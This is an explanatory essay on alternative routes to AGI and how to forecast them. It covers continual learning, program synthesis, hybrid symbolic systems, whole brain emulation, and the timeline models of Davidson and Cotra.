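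Continual learning is only part of Sutton's design, OaK ("options and knowledge"). His abstract for *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that builds its own abstractions. The agent constructs a feature, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns a way of behaving that does so (an "option"), learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with the model. A household robot might learn to detect whether a door is open, practise opening doors, learn that opening the kitchen door gets it to the fridge, and then plan its route door by door instead of one motor movement at a time.

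Sutton wants world models to answer questions as abstract as whether taking a certain job would make someone happy. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton criticised the industry for reducing world models to simulators of low-level physics. That criticism applies better to systems that generate realistic video than to JEPA, which LeCun designed to discard low-level detail.

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton also said that no existing system learns a model and then plans with it. V-JEPA 2 does this, and so did DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero in 2019. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself, as opposed to models that predict only the next second or millisecond. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it implies a smaller gap than Sutton first suggested.

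*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed. They are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed concedes that current memory chips make this impossible, but he thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. He also expects the new methods to perform worse than language models at first, so he thinks companies with products to sell will not pursue them.

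Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, agrees that continual learning matters but does not think it makes language models obsolete. He thinks learning by imitation and learning from experience complement each other, so a language model could be the foundation for learning from experience. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that continual learning can be a property of a whole system. For instance, a model with fixed weights might keep notes, search them later and be retrained periodically. If that works well enough, the product need not have the limit that Sutton correctly identifies in the model.

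David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, has produced the most striking results from learning by experience. He led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. In 2025 he and Sutton wrote an essay predicting an "era of experience", in which agents would learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, but they gave no date for AGI.

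Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and four of its six newly hired "cofounders" used to work with Silver at DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM" and its planned systems "superlearners".

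AlphaZero was given the exact rules of each game it played, and every game ended with a clear result. Few jobs offer these advantages. An AI agent working for a lawyer can't simulate a million negotiations overnight and check who won. The big AI companies already use reinforcement learning on top of language models, so they may benefit from whatever Silver discovers.

### Programs and logic

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a high score after practice on a million similar problems is weak evidence of intelligence. Each puzzle in the early ARC tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

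Chollet's preferred method is program synthesis, in which the system searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples, such as "find the largest shape, reflect it and colour it red". The system can learn a rule in this form from only a few examples and reuse it as a part of later programs. But the search is very large, since 50 basic operations allow about 10¹⁷ possible programs of ten steps. Chollet therefore wants a neural network to suggest which programs are worth trying, much as a chess player's intuition narrows down the moves. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build such a system.

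In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested search without a neural network. Their program solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series, at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone. This result supports Chollet's case for combining search with neural networks, and Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. But scaled systems were improving faster. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newer, interactive ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society.

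The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do not reliably apply a rule to every case it covers or keep facts about different individuals apart. He blames these failings for language models' confident mistakes, and he wants hybrids in which networks handle perception and language while explicit symbols represent facts and rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, released in 2024, is one such hybrid. A language model suggested additions to a diagram, a logic engine derived what followed from them, and together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. It was a good demonstration in a field where every rule is known. But Marcus advocates a broad family of systems, so it is hard to say how far along his proposal is.

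Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has designed a system called Hyperon that combines neural networks, probabilistic logic and evolutionary learning, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. All three read and write the same store of knowledge, a network of linked facts and procedures that can modify itself. The store can contain contradictions, because the logic builds a consistent picture of only the part needed for a given piece of reasoning.

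Goertzel reports in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that after several years his team has infrastructure that can run all these methods at scale, on networks of powerful machines. He says the learning methods that best suit the design could run on large networks of ordinary computers. He also describes agents called OmegaClaw that revise their own code. He is "increasingly optimistic" that his team will soon outperform the big companies' models in important practical ways, which implies it has not done so yet. Goertzel has been working towards AGI for decades, so his optimism alone should not count for much. A Hyperon system that beat a leading language model at ordinary work would be far better evidence.

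### Byrnes and the brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, does not expect language models to scale to AGI. He thinks the missing piece is the learning algorithm of the human cortex. In his view, the cortex and some related areas start out knowing almost nothing and learn a model of the world during life. Older structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain innate drives and supply the rewards that direct this learning. He thinks researchers would have to discover the algorithm but would not need to copy anyone's brain.

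Nobody has that algorithm, and Byrnes spends his time on how to make such a system safe. In 2025 he guessed that superintelligence would arrive zero to two years after the first obviously impressive system of this kind. If he is right, the method could look like a failure until shortly before it succeeds.

### Forecasting by counting missing ideas

| Researcher | Year of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
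|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI through his own plan | at least a decade, probably much more |
| Sutton | 2024 | Understanding intelligence | 25% by 2030 |
| Sutton | 2026 | AGI | 5, 10 or even 20 years |
| Sutskever | 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5–20 years |
| Chollet | 2025 | AGI | about 5 years, down from 10 |
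| Goertzel | 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2029 or 2030, perhaps 2027 |
| Marcus | 2024 | AI can do at least 8 of 10 hard tasks, such as writing a prize-worthy book | a bet at 10 to 1 that it won't happen by the end of 2027 |
| Byrnes | 2025 | AGI, if language models can't get there | would accept "less than 20%" within seven years |

These researchers judge how many ideas are missing, how far along each one is, and how long such ideas usually take to develop. They have no steadily rising curve to extend, since most of the methods barely exist. Marcus's bet is somewhat different because it gives a limit instead of a date. At those odds, he would need to be at least 91% confident to expect to break even.

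In one of his talks, Sutton rated the progress of eight parts of the OaK design, according to notes by galtay. One rating means that a part seems done, and another that it would be done if continual deep learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn) worked. A third means that there are lots of ideas but no specific proposal, and the last that the work looks easy but has to wait for everything else.

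To see what such a list implies about dates, suppose researchers must find the missing ideas one after another, and that each has a constant yearly chance of being found and takes ten years on average.

| Missing ideas | 10% chance that all are found within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 17 years | 39 years |
| 3 | 11 years | 27 years | 53 years |
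| 4 | 17 years | 37 years | 67 years |

The range in each row is wide even for a forecaster who knows exactly how many ideas are missing. In practice, forecasters don't know this, and each extra idea adds about ten years to the median. If three ideas are missing and different groups could look for them at the same time rather than one after another, the median would fall from 27 years to 16.

The ten-year average is no better supported, because forecasters can arrive at almost any figure depending on which historical examples they choose. It took about seven years to get from the first GPT model in 2018 to the widely useful language models of 2025. It took 42 years to get from an early form of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1970 to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. The first mathematical model of a neural network was published in 1943, 73 years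 before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The number of gaps depends on whose list is right. LeCun's begins with abstract prediction, Sutton's with continual learning, and Chollet's with the search for programs. The true list is longer than any of theirs if each has found a different real gap, and shorter if a single fix would close several. Sutton and Sutskever both say 5 to 20 years, but given this uncertainty, their agreement is weak evidence. People tend to give such a range when they think a problem is solvable but do not know how to solve it.

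LeCun and Sutton would accept much of this. LeCun has told people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to know the secret of AGI and promises it in ten years. Sutton said in 2024 that researchers should aim for 2030 while knowing they would probably not succeed. Because these dates are partly goals, reading them as calibrated probabilities would be a mistake.

Byrnes defends wide estimates more directly. He argues that the new paradigm may already be ten years old and described in papers that hardly anyone reads, whereas people who measure from its invention assume that nobody has invented it yet. He would instead measure from the last obscure paper to AGI, and he sees no reason why that time should be long. He also gives little weight to the record of failed predictions, since predictions of powered flight kept failing too until the Wright brothers flew. He made these points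 against a sceptic who put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The uncertainty makes such a confident denial look unreasonable, but it doesn't support a confident prediction that a new method will arrive by 2032 either.

People who hold this view can also say that their forecast ranges are wide because they include the chance that the leading route fails, which extrapolations from coding tasks leave out.

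Automated research could change this estimate more than anything else. If AI made the search for ideas five times as fast, the median for three missing ideas would drop from 27 years to a little over five. People who expect a SAR in 2027 can therefore agree with Sutton about what is missing and still expect AGI soon. Javed replies that current systems lack the skill the search requires, which is to form new abstractions from experience and plan with them. METR found that its staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed, which gives him some support, although designing an evaluation is a much smaller task than inventing a learning method.

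## The view that copying the brain could get there

Whole brain emulation would avoid the need to discover a missing learning method before building it. The human brain already learns from experience and forms abstractions, so a faithful enough copy should do so too, even if its makers never worked out how.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the roadmap from which the field still takes its definitions. They divide the work into three tasks:

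1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image them finely enough to show where neurons connect.
2. **Interpretation.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to each other) and estimates how each part responds to its inputs.
3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

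An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

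### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. At level 4 the model includes which neurons connect to which and when each one fires. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each neuron's membrane, level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell, and level 11 goes down to quantum physics. Coarser models need less computing power but more understanding, because the modeller has to know what a group of parts does before replacing it with something simpler. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, but two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

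Whole brain emulation assumes scale separation, which means that at some level the finer details stop mattering to the behaviour of the whole. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console without tracking its electrons. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains do too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Brain emulation could also succeed to different degrees. A modest emulation might produce realistic sleeping and waking activity and little else. A better one would behave and learn like a typical human, and an even better one would also have the memories of a particular person. AGI requires only an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical human, so the forecast doesn't depend on whether a copy of someone would really be that person.

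### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used the roadmap to estimate when emulation might arrive. In his model, emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a scanner that can capture a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working emulation. He didn't know when any of these would be available, so he gave each uncertain input a range and drew values from it at random.

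| Input | What each run draws |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Around level 5, give or take about one level |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Price of computing | An S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resample of historical data |
| Start of serious scanning research | Any of the next 30 years, equally likely |
| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
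| Time to learn to interpret scans | Counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

Suppose one run draws level 5, a budget of $30 million and a price curve that makes the necessary computing affordable in 2061. Research starts in 2028, scanning takes 12 years, and interpretation takes 25. The scanner is ready in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2053, but the project has to wait for affordable computing, so this run gives a date of 2061.

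Sandberg generated 100,000 runs. Among the runs in which emulation arrives, it does so before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three quarters. In 20% of all runs, computers never become good enough. Including those runs moves the median to the early 2070s.

The result depends most on the assumed future price of computing. When Sandberg used an older set of price data, computers never became good enough in 51% of runs, so the route as a whole had no median date. Among the runs that succeeded, the median was 2059. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the S-shaped curve makes prices hit a floor too early. Sandberg also tried a curve without a floor, which gave a median of 2115. That curve guarantees enough computing power eventually, but it follows the slow long-run trend instead of the faster progress after 2000.

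The budget and the level of detail matter mainly because they affect how much computing a project can buy and how much it needs. The budgets range from a million to a billion dollars, a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If the price of computing halves every two years, a billion-dollar project can therefore start about twenty years before a million-dollar one.

Computing arrived last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computing is the last obstacle, emulations of small animals will give outsiders plenty of warning. If neuroscience is last, success could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies. Sandberg wants people to take his predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

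### The inputs in 2026

Computing now looks like a smaller problem than it did in 2014. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating a human brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The simulation would run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs for somewhat more detailed neurons. At $30,000 each, 20,000 GPUs would cost $600 million, which is within Sandberg's budget range. If level 5 is detailed enough, his hardware condition is nearly met.

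Researchers have already run very large simulations. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of real-time speed. But they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation isn't a copy of a particular brain. A simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which Dueweke describes for the Allen Institute, has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It can't be a copy of a particular mouse's cortex either, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

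The largest complete wiring diagram, or connectome, is of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

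| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring diagram | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, from about ten individuals | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, mostly unchecked | About one million, or 1% |
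| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples from patients |

The last column matters because a connectome doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, so modellers need recordings from living brains to set those values. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying this to scans of larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that this works. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as the researchers would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

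The cost of mapping has fallen steeply. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and correcting the tracing software's mistakes by hand has cost about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, researchers would need to reduce the total cost to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human connectome at close to $100 billion.

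In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that correcting the tracing alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough. One reason is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to about twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. Another is labelling each neuron with its own combination of colours, which makes it easier to follow.

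Schons expects a complete emulation of a brain with under a million neurons in three to eight years, of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The later dates depend on success with the small brain. He says the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range almost to 2100. His central date is about fifteen years earlier than Sandberg's, but given that range, the two forecasts differ little. His budget for the human emulation is below his estimate of about $100 billion for a human connectome at current equipment prices, so he must be counting on costs to keep falling.

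The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes scientists as believing that human brain emulation will eventually happen. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because nobody has emulated a worm in the forty years since the first worm connectome.

### Tests against behaviour

The best evidence that wiring can produce behaviour comes from a fruit fly model that researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2024. They gave all of its roughly 140,000 neurons the same simple firing rule. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the researchers took the strength of each connection from the connectome and multiplied it by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model's feeding circuit responded much as it does in real flies. The model also reproduced part of the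 grooming response. This is impressive for a model with so little tuning, although most of its neurons were silent during the feeding test.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Some neuroscientists accused the company of misleading people, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts contact with food or dust into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and uses the activity of a few output neurons to direct the body. But separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements, and the team chose by hand how brain activity translates into movement. The virtual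 fly can't learn, and what it sees has little effect on what it does.

Two weeks later, researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. If a worm's wiring can do this, lifelike movement in a virtual fly is weak evidence that the fly's wiring produces it. Stronger evidence would be that the behaviour disappears when researchers scramble the connections. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed success criteria.

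Mineault found a similar problem in the demonstrations that spread online after the male fly's connectome came out. The virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had trained on one track and couldn't play others. Some other projects added so much trainable software that the connectome hardly mattered.

The biggest gap for AGI is learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates the rules by which neurons pass on signals, which are fairly well understood, from the rules by which connections change over hours and days. A model with only the signalling rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so Sutton's complaint about fixed weights applies to it too.

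The rules for learning are hard to discover because researchers would need to watch the same synapses for days, and the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different times. By the same analysis, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to discover the rules.

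### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried that work on emulation would lead to neuromorphic AGI first, and Eth examines this possibility by comparing what each path requires. AGI that programmers invent from scratch needs computer hardware and AI research, while neuromorphic AGI needs hardware and neuroscience. Emulation needs hardware, neuroscience and, in Eth's view, nanoscale probes inside living brains, which neuromorphic AGI probably doesn't need. Engineers who only want to borrow from the brain, as in Byrnes's search for the cortex's learning algorithm, can also fill gaps in their knowledge with algorithms of their own.

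Eth thinks emulation needs probes because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells. A neuron's branches do some of the computing, about 200 less common chemicals influence how neurons interact, and cells other than neurons affect the signals. Slices of a dead brain show structure but no activity, and neurons in a dish may behave differently from those in a brain. In an earlier paper, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth and his colleagues ranked the development of such probes as one of the two most uncertain factors for emulation by 2063.

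He also wants more work on probes for safety reasons. He considers neuromorphic AGI the most dangerous of the three types, because it would be as messy as a brain without necessarily having human compassion. He expects neuromorphic AGI and emulation to become possible at about the same time, so better probes might be enough to make emulation possible first.

Sandberg and Bostrom don't think probes are necessary. They would scan dead brains on many automated machines, experiment on living neurons in the laboratory, and keep revising the model until it was accurate enough. They also think people can copy a brain with little understanding of how the whole system works. If so, knowledge useful for emulation may be of limited use for building neuromorphic AGI, because scientists could have a complete list of a brain's parts and still not know which principles to borrow. Eth partly accepts this,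 saying that neuromorphic AGI needs more conceptual understanding than emulation does, but less knowledge of details.

Work since Eth's 2017 paper partly weakens and partly supports his argument. Expansion microscopy can show receptors and other molecules as well as cell shapes, so dead tissue can provide more information than his argument suggests. The worm experiment supports his view that researchers need measurements from living brains, although the experimenters used light rather than probes.

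Bostrom's worry looks less urgent for now, because connectome research has contributed little to AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. This is a rough figure from an appendix that Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote. A working mouse emulation could contribute more to AI, because researchers could switch off any part of it and see what happened, which is far harder in a living animal. If Schons's dates are right, they would have about ten years to look for useful principles before anyone emulated a human.

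### Help from AI, and what emulation would still be for

Google's AI program PATHFINDER already reduces the human effort of correcting a connectome by a factor of about 80. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of checked examples, and it rejects implausible connections. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the other steps as much. Researchers still have to handle brain tissue, the chemistry takes time, and a failure at one step can delay all the later ones.

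Even superintelligent AI would probably need at least a year to produce a human emulation, though six months might be enough if nearly everything went right, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Scanning a human brain in one year would take around 16,000 microscopes and 1,000–2,000 laboratory workers. Neurons grown for experiments need months to mature. Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers would want to succeed with a mouse first in case they had missed something important.

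The estimate of a year or two is far shorter than the wait until the late 2040s, but it assumes that another route has already produced AGI. For emulation to come first, the other routes would probably have to stall for about two decades while neuroscience kept advancing. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Goertzel has predicted that funding for AGI would outpace funding for brain simulation.

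Some reasons for wanting emulation disappear if another route reaches AGI first. Eth hoped that emulated researchers, chosen for their intelligence and ethics, would help make later kinds of AGI safe. Schons became interested because he thought AI based on human brains might share human values, but he is less sure of this now that AI is developing so quickly. He now sees emulations mainly as scientific instruments. For example, psychiatrists could try a treatment on a model before giving it to patients, and neuroscientists could test ideas about how neural activity produces consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention backup copies of individual people, which would require emulations that preserve memories.

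Emulations would be expensive workers, at least at first. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 human emulations at once, so an AGI from another route would probably do the same work for much less money.

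## The view that the winning route cannot be picked in advance

Each forecast described so far depends on a judgement about one method, such as how fast coding agents will improve or how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Some forecasters doubt that anyone can make these judgements well enough to pick the winning route. They estimate how long AGI should take, whichever route gets there first, without listing the routes or assigning each a probability.

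The two best-known attempts to forecast when advanced AI will arrive came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Tom Davidson started from the history of other research goals. Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power that developers could afford with the amount of computation behind human intelligence.

### Treating each year as an attempt

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year she learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether they have built AGI. She learns nothing about how their systems work or what they can do. Davidson asks what probability she should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

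The traditional tool for such a problem is the rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of the past N days, and he answered (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same reasoning, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of another year without it is 65/66, and the chance of AGI within 16 years is 20%.

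Davidson rejects this figure because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. The rule's result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

His solution is to choose the starting chance, which he calls the first-trial probability, f. The rest follows in three steps:

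1. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. Describe beliefs about p by a curve proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1), where b = 1/f − 1. The average value of p under this curve is 1/(1 + b), which equals f.
2. A year passes without AGI. The chance of that was 1 − p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by 1 − p, which shifts belief towards smaller values of p.
3. After n such years the curve is proportional to (1 − p)^(b + n − 1). This is the original curve with b + n in place of b, so the average value of p is now 1/(1 + b + n), or 1/(1/f + n).

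The next trial therefore succeeds with probability 1/(1/f + n), as if the forecaster had started with an imaginary record of one success in 1/f attempts and added each real failure to it. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2.

Davidson's preferred value of f is 1/300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/364 and the chance of failure was 363/364. If 2021 failed, the chance of failure in 2022 was 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 for 2036. The product of these 16 fractions simplifies to 363/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%.

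The 64 failures hardly matter here because they lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. This weakens a common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for so long. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 4% must have thought AGI extremely hard before anyone tried to build it.

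Research may also differ from a lottery because AGI may need many separate achievements. Davidson tested versions in which it does, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same and assuming nothing about how many achievements remained. The 4% rose to about 5% with two required achievements and 7% with a hundred, because early success is less likely in these versions, which leaves more of the probability for later decades.

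### Where the starting chance comes from

To choose f, Davidson looked at four groups of comparable events.

| Comparison | Evidence | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of established scientific fields | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to arrive per decade | Below 1/100 |
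| Inventions that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in the next year | About 1/170 |

His conservative estimate is much lower than the 75-year median suggests because the list of scientific goals contains only successes. He thinks this group is the most relevant and mathematics the least, and he calls all four arguments fairly weak. He considers values from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. These give a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036, so the answer depends mostly on a number he chose partly by intuition.

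### Counting researchers or computing power

Counting calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 as equally good chances to build AGI, although far more people were working on it in 2020. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, and as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far.

Both raise the forecast because AI research has grown unusually fast. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the effective number of researchers in the United States, so each year contains more trials than in a typical field. Computing power was growing even faster, and Davidson considered scenarios in which the largest training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion.

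| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column excludes failures before 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Someone who thinks earlier researchers never had a real chance can therefore stay optimistic.

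Davidson's overall forecast gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30%, and the possibility that AGI can never be built 10%. These weights change as trials fail, because versions that gave AGI a high probability by 2020 have lost credibility. The forecast puts the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure is 1% under cautious settings and 18% under aggressive ones.

### Biological anchors

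Cotra's 2020 draft report forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computing power it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much.

Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so she divided her probability among six hypotheses, which Epoch AI summarises, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

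| Hypothesis | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback | 10% |
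| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% |

The horizon is how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better. If each training example lasts an hour instead of a second, and nothing else changes, training takes 3,600 times as much computing power.

These hypotheses cover a very wide range. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, its first 30 years come to about 10²⁴ operations, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10⁴¹ operations. She also assumed that machine learning was less efficient than a brain, which raised most of the requirements.

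She then projected the price of computing, the amount developers would spend, and the improvement in algorithms, which lets them train an equally good system with less computing. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution that the largest project could afford by then. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a chance of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These dates are for when the training run becomes affordable, so a working system could arrive later.

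Cotra's method is less neutral between routes than Davidson's because it assumes that training some neural network with enough computing power will succeed. It therefore doesn't help a forecaster who expects AGI to come from a scanned brain. Within that assumption, a forecaster doesn't need to know which network will work, and the evolution hypothesis even allows for researchers who understand very little and have to search blindly.

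### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She later gave a median of 2031 or 2032 for a less demanding milestone. In her original model, the chance of transformative AI by 2032 was about 10%.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast. He thinks she was right about most of what critics disputed, including the importance of computing power and the boom in data centres. Her large mistake was to expect algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. Training compute also grew somewhat faster than she expected. Together, the two differences made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

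At the rate Cotra expected, a trillionfold increase in effective compute starting in 2020 would take almost 22 years and finish in 2041 or 2042. At the measured rate, it would take less than 12 years and finish around the end of 2031.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't aim directly at a goal that nobody had reached. Later work found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction.

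Alexander argues that correcting this one number would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. He cites John Crox, who in 2025 put Epoch AI's measurements into a later model of Davidson's that includes AI speeding up its own research. Crox's date for automating the whole economy moved from 2040 to about 2030, but the new growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Neither Cotra's hypotheses nor her growth rates included this evidence about what existing systems can do.

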